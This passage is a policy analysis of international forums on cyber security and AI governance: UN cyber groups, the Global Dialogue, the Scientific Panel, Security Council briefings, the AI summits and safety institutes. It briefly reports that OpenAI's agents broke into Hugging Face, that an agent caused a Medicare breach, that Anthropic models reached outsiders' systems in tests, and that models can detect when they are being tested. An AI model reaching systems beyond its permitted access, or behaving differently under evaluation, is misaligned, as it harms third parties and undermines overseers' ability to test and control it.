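| Question | Expert groups, 2004–2021 | Open groups, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the room? | 15 to 25 states | Any of 193 states; 71 to 92 spoke at each session of the second group |
| How candid could they be? | Closed meetings, with no public record of who said what | Mostly public sessions; some compromises reached in private |
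| What expertise did they have? | Government officials; no seats for companies | Government officials, with a limited role for companies and campaigners |
| What came out? | Four agreed reports and the eleven norms | Five agreed reports, the contact directory and a permanent forum |
| What followed? | All states endorsed the norms, but no UN body checks compliance | More than 120 states joined the directory; compliance still unchecked |

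The head counts understate participation in the open group because they leave out states that let a regional group speak for them. Even so, most members did not speak for themselves at a typical session.

The open group admitted every state but restricted participation by people outside government. Governments kept the vast majority of interested organisations out of the first group's formal sessions. In the second, a single state could still block an organisation, although the chair encouraged governments to do so sparingly and explain their reasons. Admitted organisations could speak at a session set aside for them but had no part in the decisions. A forum can therefore include every state and still lack the companies that run much of the world's digital infrastructure.

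### Whether states keep the norms

In December 2015, five months after the experts published the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denied involvement. If the charge is right, Russia broke the norm on critical infrastructure within months of its publication, even though a Russian expert had helped to write it.

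*Multilateral cooperation and confidence-building in cyberspace*, from the Berlin think tank SWP, reports that cyber incidents involving states or groups they control are rising worldwide. In 2023, governments adopted the UN's *OEWG 2021-2025 second annual progress report (APR)*, which said that the threats had intensified.

These facts support the objection that neither format changed how states behave, but they don't prove it. There are more systems to attack than in 2015, much of the hacking is spying that the norms do not cover, and nobody outside a government can count the attacks it decided not to make. Many alleged breaches are also hard to judge, because the norm on infrastructure applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments disagree about what those obligations are. Only 37 states have published their views on how that law applies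 (Khotcholava 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*).

Governments cite the norms when they accuse each other. During the open group's sessions, several governments described cyber operations in armed conflicts as examples of states failing to follow the norms. The norms have given states a common standard for complaints, but there is little evidence that they have prevented attacks.

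### The permanent forum

In July 2025, all members of the second open group accepted its final report, which completed the plan for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. With a permanent body, states no longer have to vote every few years on what kind of group to set up next. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic meetings each year, and a review conference at the end (Global Partners Digital, 2026).

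The first session, in March 2026, ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would lead the two thematic groups, as Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reported. States adopted the agenda in July. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the group on capacity-building. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* notes that Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those that said all members should have chosen the leaders. States had again blocked some organisations from taking part.

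Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian association NAMIB. The dispute over new rules has thus carried over into the permanent forum, along with the norms. The forum's first practical test is the meeting of the thematic groups, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

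### How far the comparison carries to AI

Delegates in July described AI as a tool that finds software flaws faster and lets less skilled attackers do more harm. The existing norms apply directly to cyber attacks that use AI, since a state that uses an AI agent to damage a power grid breaks the same norm as one that employs human hackers. Some delegates also asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's other talks on AI.

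The comparison is weaker for AI development. The eleven norms apply to states, which know what their own hackers do and can order them to stop. A private company decides how to train a frontier model, and its government may know little about the training. Even in military AI, industry plays "an increasingly decisive role", according to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a proposed set of voluntary guidelines for companies.

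The Medicare breach shows a gap in these measures. Under the third norm, states should not "knowingly" let others use their territory for wrongful acts, but nothing suggests that the American government knew what OpenAI's agent was doing. The contact directory might have helped Australian officials find the right person in Washington, but that person would still have had to ask OpenAI what had happened.

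A small group writing norms for frontier AI would therefore need to include people from the companies that build it, or at least governments that can make those companies share what they know. Other states could then endorse and adapt the norms, as they did for cyber security. But a forum that let any government exclude a company would risk losing expertise it needed.

The process was also slow. The first expert group met in 2004, and the norms came in 2015. The contact directory took another nine years to go from proposal to working list. AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so norms for AI that took as long would describe systems no longer in use.

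## The United Nations: the Global Dialogue and the Security Council

In the cyber talks, a small group of governments wrote norms and the other UN members endorsed them later. For AI, UN members instead opened a forum to every state before anyone had drafted a rule, and they appointed scientists to give all states the same evidence. The Security Council, which has 15 members, five of them with a veto, has separately discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI systems.

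### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The plan came from the advisory body that had counted 118 countries outside the leading AI initiatives. In September 2024 the body proposed a scientific panel, similar to the UN's bodies on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular dialogue that would use the panel's work and move towards a shared framework for governing AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that governments accepted both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details, and in August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus.

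Governments that joined the consensus wanted different things from it. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for strong capacity-building and a meaningful part in the process. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of people from outside government. The United States let the text pass, although it showed at the same meeting that it was willing to stand alone, asking for a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and casting the only vote against.

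CSIS takes the resolution's limit to non-military AI as a sign that states prefer to discuss weapons in security forums. The boundary is hard to maintain because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an army's. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring.

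### The Scientific Panel and its independence

More than 2,600 candidates competed for the Scientific Panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres proposed a list, and in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on it. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

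The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's summary of the debate. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

Other governments disagreed about how much direction to give the scientists. Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish their own procedures for writing reports, weighing evidence and handling differences of opinion. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries' voices heard. CSIS had anticipated this disagreement in 2025, when many Western states wanted a panel chosen on merit and run by experts, while many developing countries insisted that states had the right to shape it.

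The Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented it at the Dialogue a few days later. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to children's safety. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, it found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The Panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. On the AI divide, it found that poorer countries lack both access to AI and influence over how it develops.

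Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) highlights the Panel's finding that more than 40 types of governance instrument exist worldwide, but that most governance is voluntary and happens inside companies.

The Panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. It did not recommend a way to handle this. The co-chairs feared politicising the evidence, which makes sense for a body that the United States already wanted to get rid of. But their refusal to make recommendations mostly hurts governments with few specialists of their own, which receive a careful list of dangers and must work out the remedies alone.

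The rule against recommendations applies to the Panel's reports, but its members remain free to campaign. In September Bengio asked the Security Council for a licensing system for frontier AI, and news reports of his speech identified him as the Panel's co-chair. A government that dislikes licensing could reasonably wonder whether his preference had influenced the report. But leading scientists usually have opinions about their subject, and a panel of people who had none would probably be weak. Publishing the procedures, as Britain had asked, would help outsiders judge whether members kept their opinions out of the findings.

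A week after the report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three other outside researchers wrote in the title of a Tech Policy Press article that the report "does not establish its independence". Tanner and colleagues list the article among their sources.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 was in effect a test of whether governments from most of the world could usefully discuss AI in one place, with companies, scientists and campaigners, when nobody had to sign anything at the end.

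Preparations for the Dialogue took six months. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Given where the submissions came from, this split was probably not only between rich and poor countries. Submissions were voluntary, so the ranking of priorities is not a representative survey of any group.

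The organisers arranged the discussions under four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the AI divide between countries
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the timetable for the first day. After an opening ceremony of 70 minutes, the Panel had an hour to present its report. Ministers and other senior officials then had two hours and the other participants one. In the afternoon, separate sessions on the first two themes ran at the same time, so a delegation of one person had to choose between them. A later plenary dealt with a "Dialogue of Dialogues", the idea that the UN should connect existing initiatives on AI.

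Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, with more than 60 ministers among over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 organisations also took part. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By the lower count, at least 30 UN members sent no delegation.

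Guterres opened the meeting with a call for a global system of governance, and proposed a pledge on children's safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States, talked about economic growth, liberty and adopting AI. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for money and measurable progress to back the commitments governments had made.

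The result was an 18-page summary, which the two co-chairs published on 8 September. They were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's new cyber forum. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided governments weigh its risks and build countries' capacity as well as their access.
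2. Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Governments and developers must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Governing AI is too big a task for any one government, company or institution, so they need to cooperate, and the UN is well placed to bring them together because every state belongs to it.

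Probably no government would publicly reject any of these four points. They are the co-chairs' own observations, and no delegation had to accept them. Three of the four match themes on the agenda fairly closely. Safety, the top priority for most groups outside government, appears mainly as a wish for approaches that are "inclusive and interoperable", meaning that different countries' rules should work together. The co-chairs reported no convergence on how to test a frontier model or when a developer should stop.

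Even the agreement on human rights looks weak when the delegations' statements are compared. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, makes that comparison. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, nor did Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for it in February, so the bloc's silence did not reflect the view of every member. Omitting human rights from a short speech is also weaker evidence of disagreement than opposing them would be. Still, the scholars conclude that a global approach based on human rights divides governments, and that universal access to AI is the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

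Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, object to that theme's assumption that more access is always good, because it draws attention away from who profits when an unreliable technology spreads. They also found that the use of AI in war and in domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue. The mandate explains why war received little attention, but not why surveillance did, since police can carry it out without any military involvement.

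The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

Participants gave the meeting mixed reviews. Small groups that met under the Chatham House rule, at a Geneva event the Global Network Initiative helped organise, agreed that the UN had created places to exchange views. But they complained that nobody could see how their contributions affected the results. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened two weeks later were somewhat more positive. Several thought the Panel's report had taken the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety, and more than one saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

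The first Dialogue showed that a meeting on AI open to all states can attract most governments and reveal their priorities. Nobody asked the governments to make concessions, so the meeting did not test whether they would.

### The Security Council and frontier AI

The Security Council discussed AI before the Dialogue existed. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on it in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another in September 2025. The meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a loss of human control.

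The Council meeting followed a summer of incidents, which Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems during tests. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all addressed the Council, so it heard from a company that had suffered a break-in as well as from two whose models had reached outsiders' systems.

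Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. The table, based mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), shows what each speaker asked of governments or companies.

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements that promote systems safe by design; licensing of frontier AI |
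| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for warning others of vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to evaluate models and verify promises; common safety tests; notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what an agent did; stronger standards for disclosing incidents; wider use of open-source AI |

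All four wanted better incident reporting. This is probably the easiest request for governments to meet, because reporting incidents does not require anyone to stop development.

They disagreed more about how to restrain AI and who should control it. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. Taken literally, that standard would stop some of the industry's current work, because reliable methods of control are lagging, according to the Panel. He did not ask the Council to enforce it. Delangue thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while the rest had none. Open-source tools would help with that problem but would make a dangerous model harder to recall.

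All three companies were American. Before the meeting, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that representatives of two Chinese developers would also brief the Council. Accounts of the meeting name neither among the speakers. The Council therefore heard from companies in only one of the two countries that lead the industry.

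France argued that the Council should be involved because AI is a matter of international security. It said AI makes expertise in computing, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and that this expertise has both peaceful and harmful uses. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese news report on the session, describes the governments' speeches. France's foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

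Russia's delegate wanted inclusive talks based on consensus, much as China did, but said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Russia was closer to the United States than to France on that point.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can adopt decisions binding every member state. Its September meeting was a briefing, at which members listen and make statements, and it produced no binding decision. The United States and China could each veto a binding decision on frontier AI, and such a decision would have to restrain those two governments and the companies under their law.

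### American resistance and Chinese support

A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part. It voted against the Panel in February 2026, but an American official spoke at the Dialogue in July. In September, Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University.

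The United States now accepts that governments should talk about AI, and it was arranging an incident channel with China that same month. But it still objects to any body that could tell American companies what to do. Under that position, it could work with a forum that only holds discussions, as long as it trusts the forum not to go further.

CSIS gives several reasons for this resistance. The Trump administration thinks that international rules would slow American innovation, and in its AI plan of July 2025 it complained of "burdensome regulations" and growing Chinese influence in the bodies that write them. It would rather set standards by selling American technology, since a country that builds its systems on American chips and models tends to accept the rules that come with them. It also doubted the largest dangers, and in 2025 Kratsios called existential risk, the idea that AI might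 destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation". Earlier American administrations, including Trump's first, were much friendlier to international agreements on AI, and in 2019 the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's principles.

China wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, which it says must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". In 2025 its vice foreign minister attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls on chips. Rules that need broad consent would reduce American influence, and CSIS argues that Beijing sees a chance to weaken American leadership and win goodwill, especially while the United States is withdrawing from international talks.

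This is a Washington think tank's view of a rival, though China's conduct fits it fairly well. China also had reason to expect a friendly audience, because it often speaks alongside the Group of 77 and promotes the capacity-building that most governments at the Dialogue wanted. Its argument that every country deserves a seat could still be right, even if its reasons for making it are selfish.

### Why developing countries prefer the UN

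Developing countries had their own reasons for supporting the Dialogue. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 of them in UN negotiations on AI, compares it with two other efforts. One is a planned UN convention on tax, which many poorer countries want because they consider the OECD's arrangements unfair. The other is a platform where indebted countries can work together in a debt system largely run by creditors. In both cases these countries are trying to change rules that others wrote, and have found it painful.

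With AI, these states hope to take part before the rules become hard to change. Oweke describes their support for the UN as prevention, since they expect to depend on technology and standards that they did not help develop. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol late could still bargain over its terms because the first members needed them. A small economy that buys its AI from abroad has less to bargain with, so an early hearing is worth more to it.

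Some of these governments also brought practical proposals to Geneva. Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House describes as a modest set of shared tools. Countries would use the same terms, comparable risk classes and incident reports that other countries can read, and would test models in several languages. A country could adopt these tools without waiting for the United States or China.

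### Strengths and weaknesses of the UN as a venue

The answers to the five questions differ sharply between the two bodies.

| Question | Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Security Council, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the room? | Delegations from 163 countries; over 1,000 organisations | 15 members; one scientist; three company heads |
| How candid could they be? | Mostly prepared public statements; freer talk at side events | Public statements |
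| What expertise did they have? | A report by 40 experts; researchers and companies | Direct knowledge of frontier AI, but no Chinese company |
| What came out? | A summary by the two co-chairs | Requests and national positions |
| What followed? | A second session and a mandate to seek common understandings | No common baselines for frontier AI two months later |

The Dialogue's clearest advantage is that states take part as equals, without needing an invitation from a host. Many more of them now want to speak about AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022. But an equal right to speak doesn't give a small country the staff to use it. The UN's cyber forum had to train diplomats and pay for their travel before participation widened, and the AI Dialogue will probably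 need to do the same.

The UN's supporters also claim that it has legitimacy. Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the UN's strength lies in combining universal membership with political legitimacy, though the same breadth makes agreement harder. Legitimacy also depends on what happens to people's contributions, which is why the complaint from Geneva about invisible influence matters. A government whose proposal disappears without explanation has taken part but has hardly been heard.

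The Dialogue also has the advantage of feeding into later negotiations. National AI summits end with a declaration that the next host can ignore, whereas the Dialogue's summaries go to governments that must then agree on priorities and review the Compact. Oweke thinks this could produce the concrete results that the summits lack. But the link to negotiations also worries the United States, since many supporters hope for what could fairly be called a "drift toward global governance". If they promote this too openly, they may lose the United States, the participant they most need.

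Critics reply that a universal forum can only agree on what its least willing member will accept. CSIS saw a "minimum common denominator" in the resolution that created the Dialogue, and the four areas of convergence appear similarly minimal. The minimum may be enough for some purposes. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is deliberately narrow but would be valuable if every state accepted it. The objection is much stronger for rules on training frontier models, because the least willing member may be one of the two countries that matter most.

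Another weakness is that delegates mostly read out prepared positions. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! remark that dialogues are "not concurrent monologues". Prepared speeches are still useful because anyone can compare them afterwards, as these scholars did when they found the gap over human rights. But bargaining needs more privacy. States in the second cyber group reached some of their compromises in private, and a forum on AI could leave time for that between its public sessions.

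American reluctance is harder to answer. CSIS judged in 2025 that the US rejection of the Dialogue greatly reduced its relevance in the near term, because governing a technology is difficult without the country that leads it. Chatham House replies that the UN can still help other countries make their rules compatible and agree on basic safety standards. That is true of incident forms, watermarks on AI-generated images and training for regulators, but not of decisions to train or release a dangerous model, because an American company can do either regardless of what the other 192 states have agreed.

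The UN is also slow. Many of its procedures date from what the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* calls "an era of telegrams". The first Dialogue came 22 months after the advisory body's report, and the second will come ten months after the first. If AI agents' capacity for software tasks keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will multiply by about 2.7 to 5.7 in those ten months.

Some parts of the UN move faster. The Panel had published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by the time the General Assembly opened in September, and the Council met on frontier AI later that month. The Panel's scientists and a Council president can act without first asking 193 governments. Decisions that all those governments must agree on take longer, so the UN is better placed to spread news of a danger quickly than to settle on a response.

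### The red-lines deadline and the review of the Compact

In September 2025 a group of scientists, AI company staff and campaigners pressed for faster action. Their Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. According to The Verge Today, more than 70 organisations signed, along with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The organisers wanted a political agreement, which is easier to reach than a treaty.

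By early December 2026 governments had not reached an agreement. On 24 November Guterres was still asking them, in another Security Council debate, to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to check risks, Xinhua reported. The Dialogue could not have met the deadline, because its first session had no mandate to negotiate and its second comes four months too late.

That second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a small Caribbean state, as co-chairs. As well as running the meeting, they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas", de Mooij explains in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Their job is harder than López and Tammsaar's was, because governments will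 have to settle on shared wording for the first time in this process, and any of them may object.

Those understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which should take place between September and December 2027. The Compact's text, in the UN's *Follow-up and review action 13*, schedules the review "during the eighty-second session of the General Assembly", which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year. A document the Assembly adopted in December 2025 refers to the review as a "2027 high-level meeting", according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*. Published accounts differ on the date. Tanner and colleagues put it in May 2027, before the session opens, while de Mooij puts it in September 2027 and Oweke between October 2027 and August 2028.

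Guterres, who has promoted both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that a new Secretary-General might give it less attention. The Panel's members have a mandate until February 2029, but the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York, unless governments renew it.

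## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits got under way much faster than the UN's Global Dialogue. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea less than seven months later.

The summits can move quickly because they have almost no rules. The host government chooses the guests, sets the theme and steers the closing text, and the series has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Even the choice of the next host is informal. According to the Swiss Federal Council, a Swiss minister mentioned his country's interest in hosting at the Paris summit in 2025. A year later, the Swiss president met India's prime minister in New Delhi and secured the 2027 summit for Switzerland.

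### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They focused on frontier AI, particularly the risks that people would misuse it or lose control of it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150, including company heads, academics and campaigners.

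Some participants wanted much more than a declaration. They suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and that governments should test models during training. The British chair listed these ideas for later summits. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reports that South Korea's science minister called for an international AI organisation under the UN.

On the smaller second day, ten countries and the EU agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had helped agree the summit's general text but was absent from these talks on how to act on it. Asked why, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, because its policy was to engage with China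 but also guard against risks, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters.

Two results of the Bletchley summit have lasted. Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI.

### Seoul, May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and one, Zhipu, was Chinese. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks and the threshold above which it would consider them intolerable. Each also pledged to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that threshold, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle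 East*.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a matching promise to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and to discuss proposals before the summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China took part in person but did not sign. Leaders from ten countries and the EU also backed cooperation among safety institutes.

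### Paris, February 2025

The French government "chose to move away from the safety focus" at its summit and promoted open innovation, sustainability and inclusion instead, a member of the summit's steering committee writes in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*. Safety became part of one of five themes; the other four were work, innovation, public interest AI and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Current AI, a new foundation for public interest AI, started with $400 million.

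Fifty-eight countries backed the final statement, according to the EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation", while Britain, which had started the summit series, found the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The statement did not include the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

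### New Delhi, February 2026

India's meeting, the AI Impact Summit, was on the scale of a trade fair. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* reports more than 500,000 visitors. The declaration came out a day late with 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia. More endorsements followed, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU.

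The New Delhi Declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings. One is secure and trusted AI, and most of the others concern access, skills, science and growth. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". During the week, the American delegation offered foreign buyers help financing and installing American AI, and repeated that the United States rejects global governance.

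People who wanted to talk about frontier safety did so mainly at side events. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a group called AI Safety Connect held a day of panels and a closed workshop, and later brought ministers from Singapore and Malaysia on stage with the head of the OECD. The group also meets at the UN General Assembly, because its founder thinks one summit a year is too slow.

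### Why the agenda moved away from safety

In the 27 months between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, safety went from the only subject to one of seven headings, while the number of countries endorsing the final text roughly tripled. The newcomers may have shifted the focus, given that governments at the UN Dialogue ranked capacity-building first.

The order of events doesn't support this. Twenty-five of the 28 countries at Bletchley also signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign, while Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, did. The invitation list had barely changed, but Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Only leaders from rich countries and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals".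 India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the ministers' text on severe risks, so although poorer countries may want more than safety from a summit, these four did not object to discussing it.

The hosts' interests better explain the summits' agendas, since a host puts money and prestige into a summit and naturally wants it to serve those interests. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* described at the time how France had chosen its five themes well before its summit. India wanted to put the Global South at the centre.

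France had settled its themes before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, so his administration can't have caused the change in Paris, though it did reinforce it. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", and called the summits' move from "safety" to "impact" a positive development, though perhaps a cosmetic one. The United States then endorsed a text about voluntary principles and growth. A future host will struggle to get an American signature on anything stricter.

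The evidence that wider membership by itself pushed safety aside is weak. Four summits are too few to separate the effect of membership cleanly from that of the host's chosen theme, particularly since hosts also choose the guests. France and India wanted both a broad agenda and a broad audience.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's report has continued after the agenda that produced it ended. An interim version came out six months after Bletchley, before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio leads the academics who write it, and an advisory panel with members from the participating countries comments on their work. Like the UN's Scientific Panel, the academics summarise evidence and leave policy to governments.

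The report probably survived because it had its own chair, writers and British support, so work on it could continue whatever France or India put on the summit programme. The 2026 edition warned that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests agreed at Bletchley less reliable.

The UN has had a similar report since July 2026, and Bengio is a chair of both. The UN's version has a stronger claim to legitimacy because the General Assembly approved its experts, but it took much longer to appear. The two bodies can check each other's findings, but sharing a chair makes them less independent than they look, and small ministries have to read both reports.

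### The network of safety institutes

The leaders in Seoul wanted their safety institutes to work together, and in November 2024 the institutes formed a network. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU.

The members have mainly worked together by running the same tests on the same models and comparing results. This takes care because two laboratories can get different scores from one model by wording a question differently. They held three such exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The first used an open-weight model from Meta, and the third tested AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or help with fraud in several languages.

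Governments have since dropped the word "safety" from much of this work. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflects the members' joint work, which is measuring models. It also made it easier for an American administration that disliked talk of safety to stay in the network.

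The network does not alert its members to incidents. Australia belongs to it, but its institute still learned of the Medicare breach late. Shared test methods could help officials judge such an agent, but only once somebody has told them about it.

### Whether the companies kept their Seoul promises

The easiest promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had found published policies from twelve companies. Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two had made the pledge later. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the sixteen, was not on METR's list, and neither was Mistral, Europe's best-known developer. Some of the ten missed the deadline or had published only a draft by then.

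Ten out of sixteen is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty. But each company chose its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the framework when it likes. This makes it almost impossible for outsiders to check the promise to stop. A company that never reports reaching a threshold may be careful, or it may have set the threshold high. The safety standard that Sam Altman described to the Security Council in 2026 was close to what OpenAI had already signed in Seoul.

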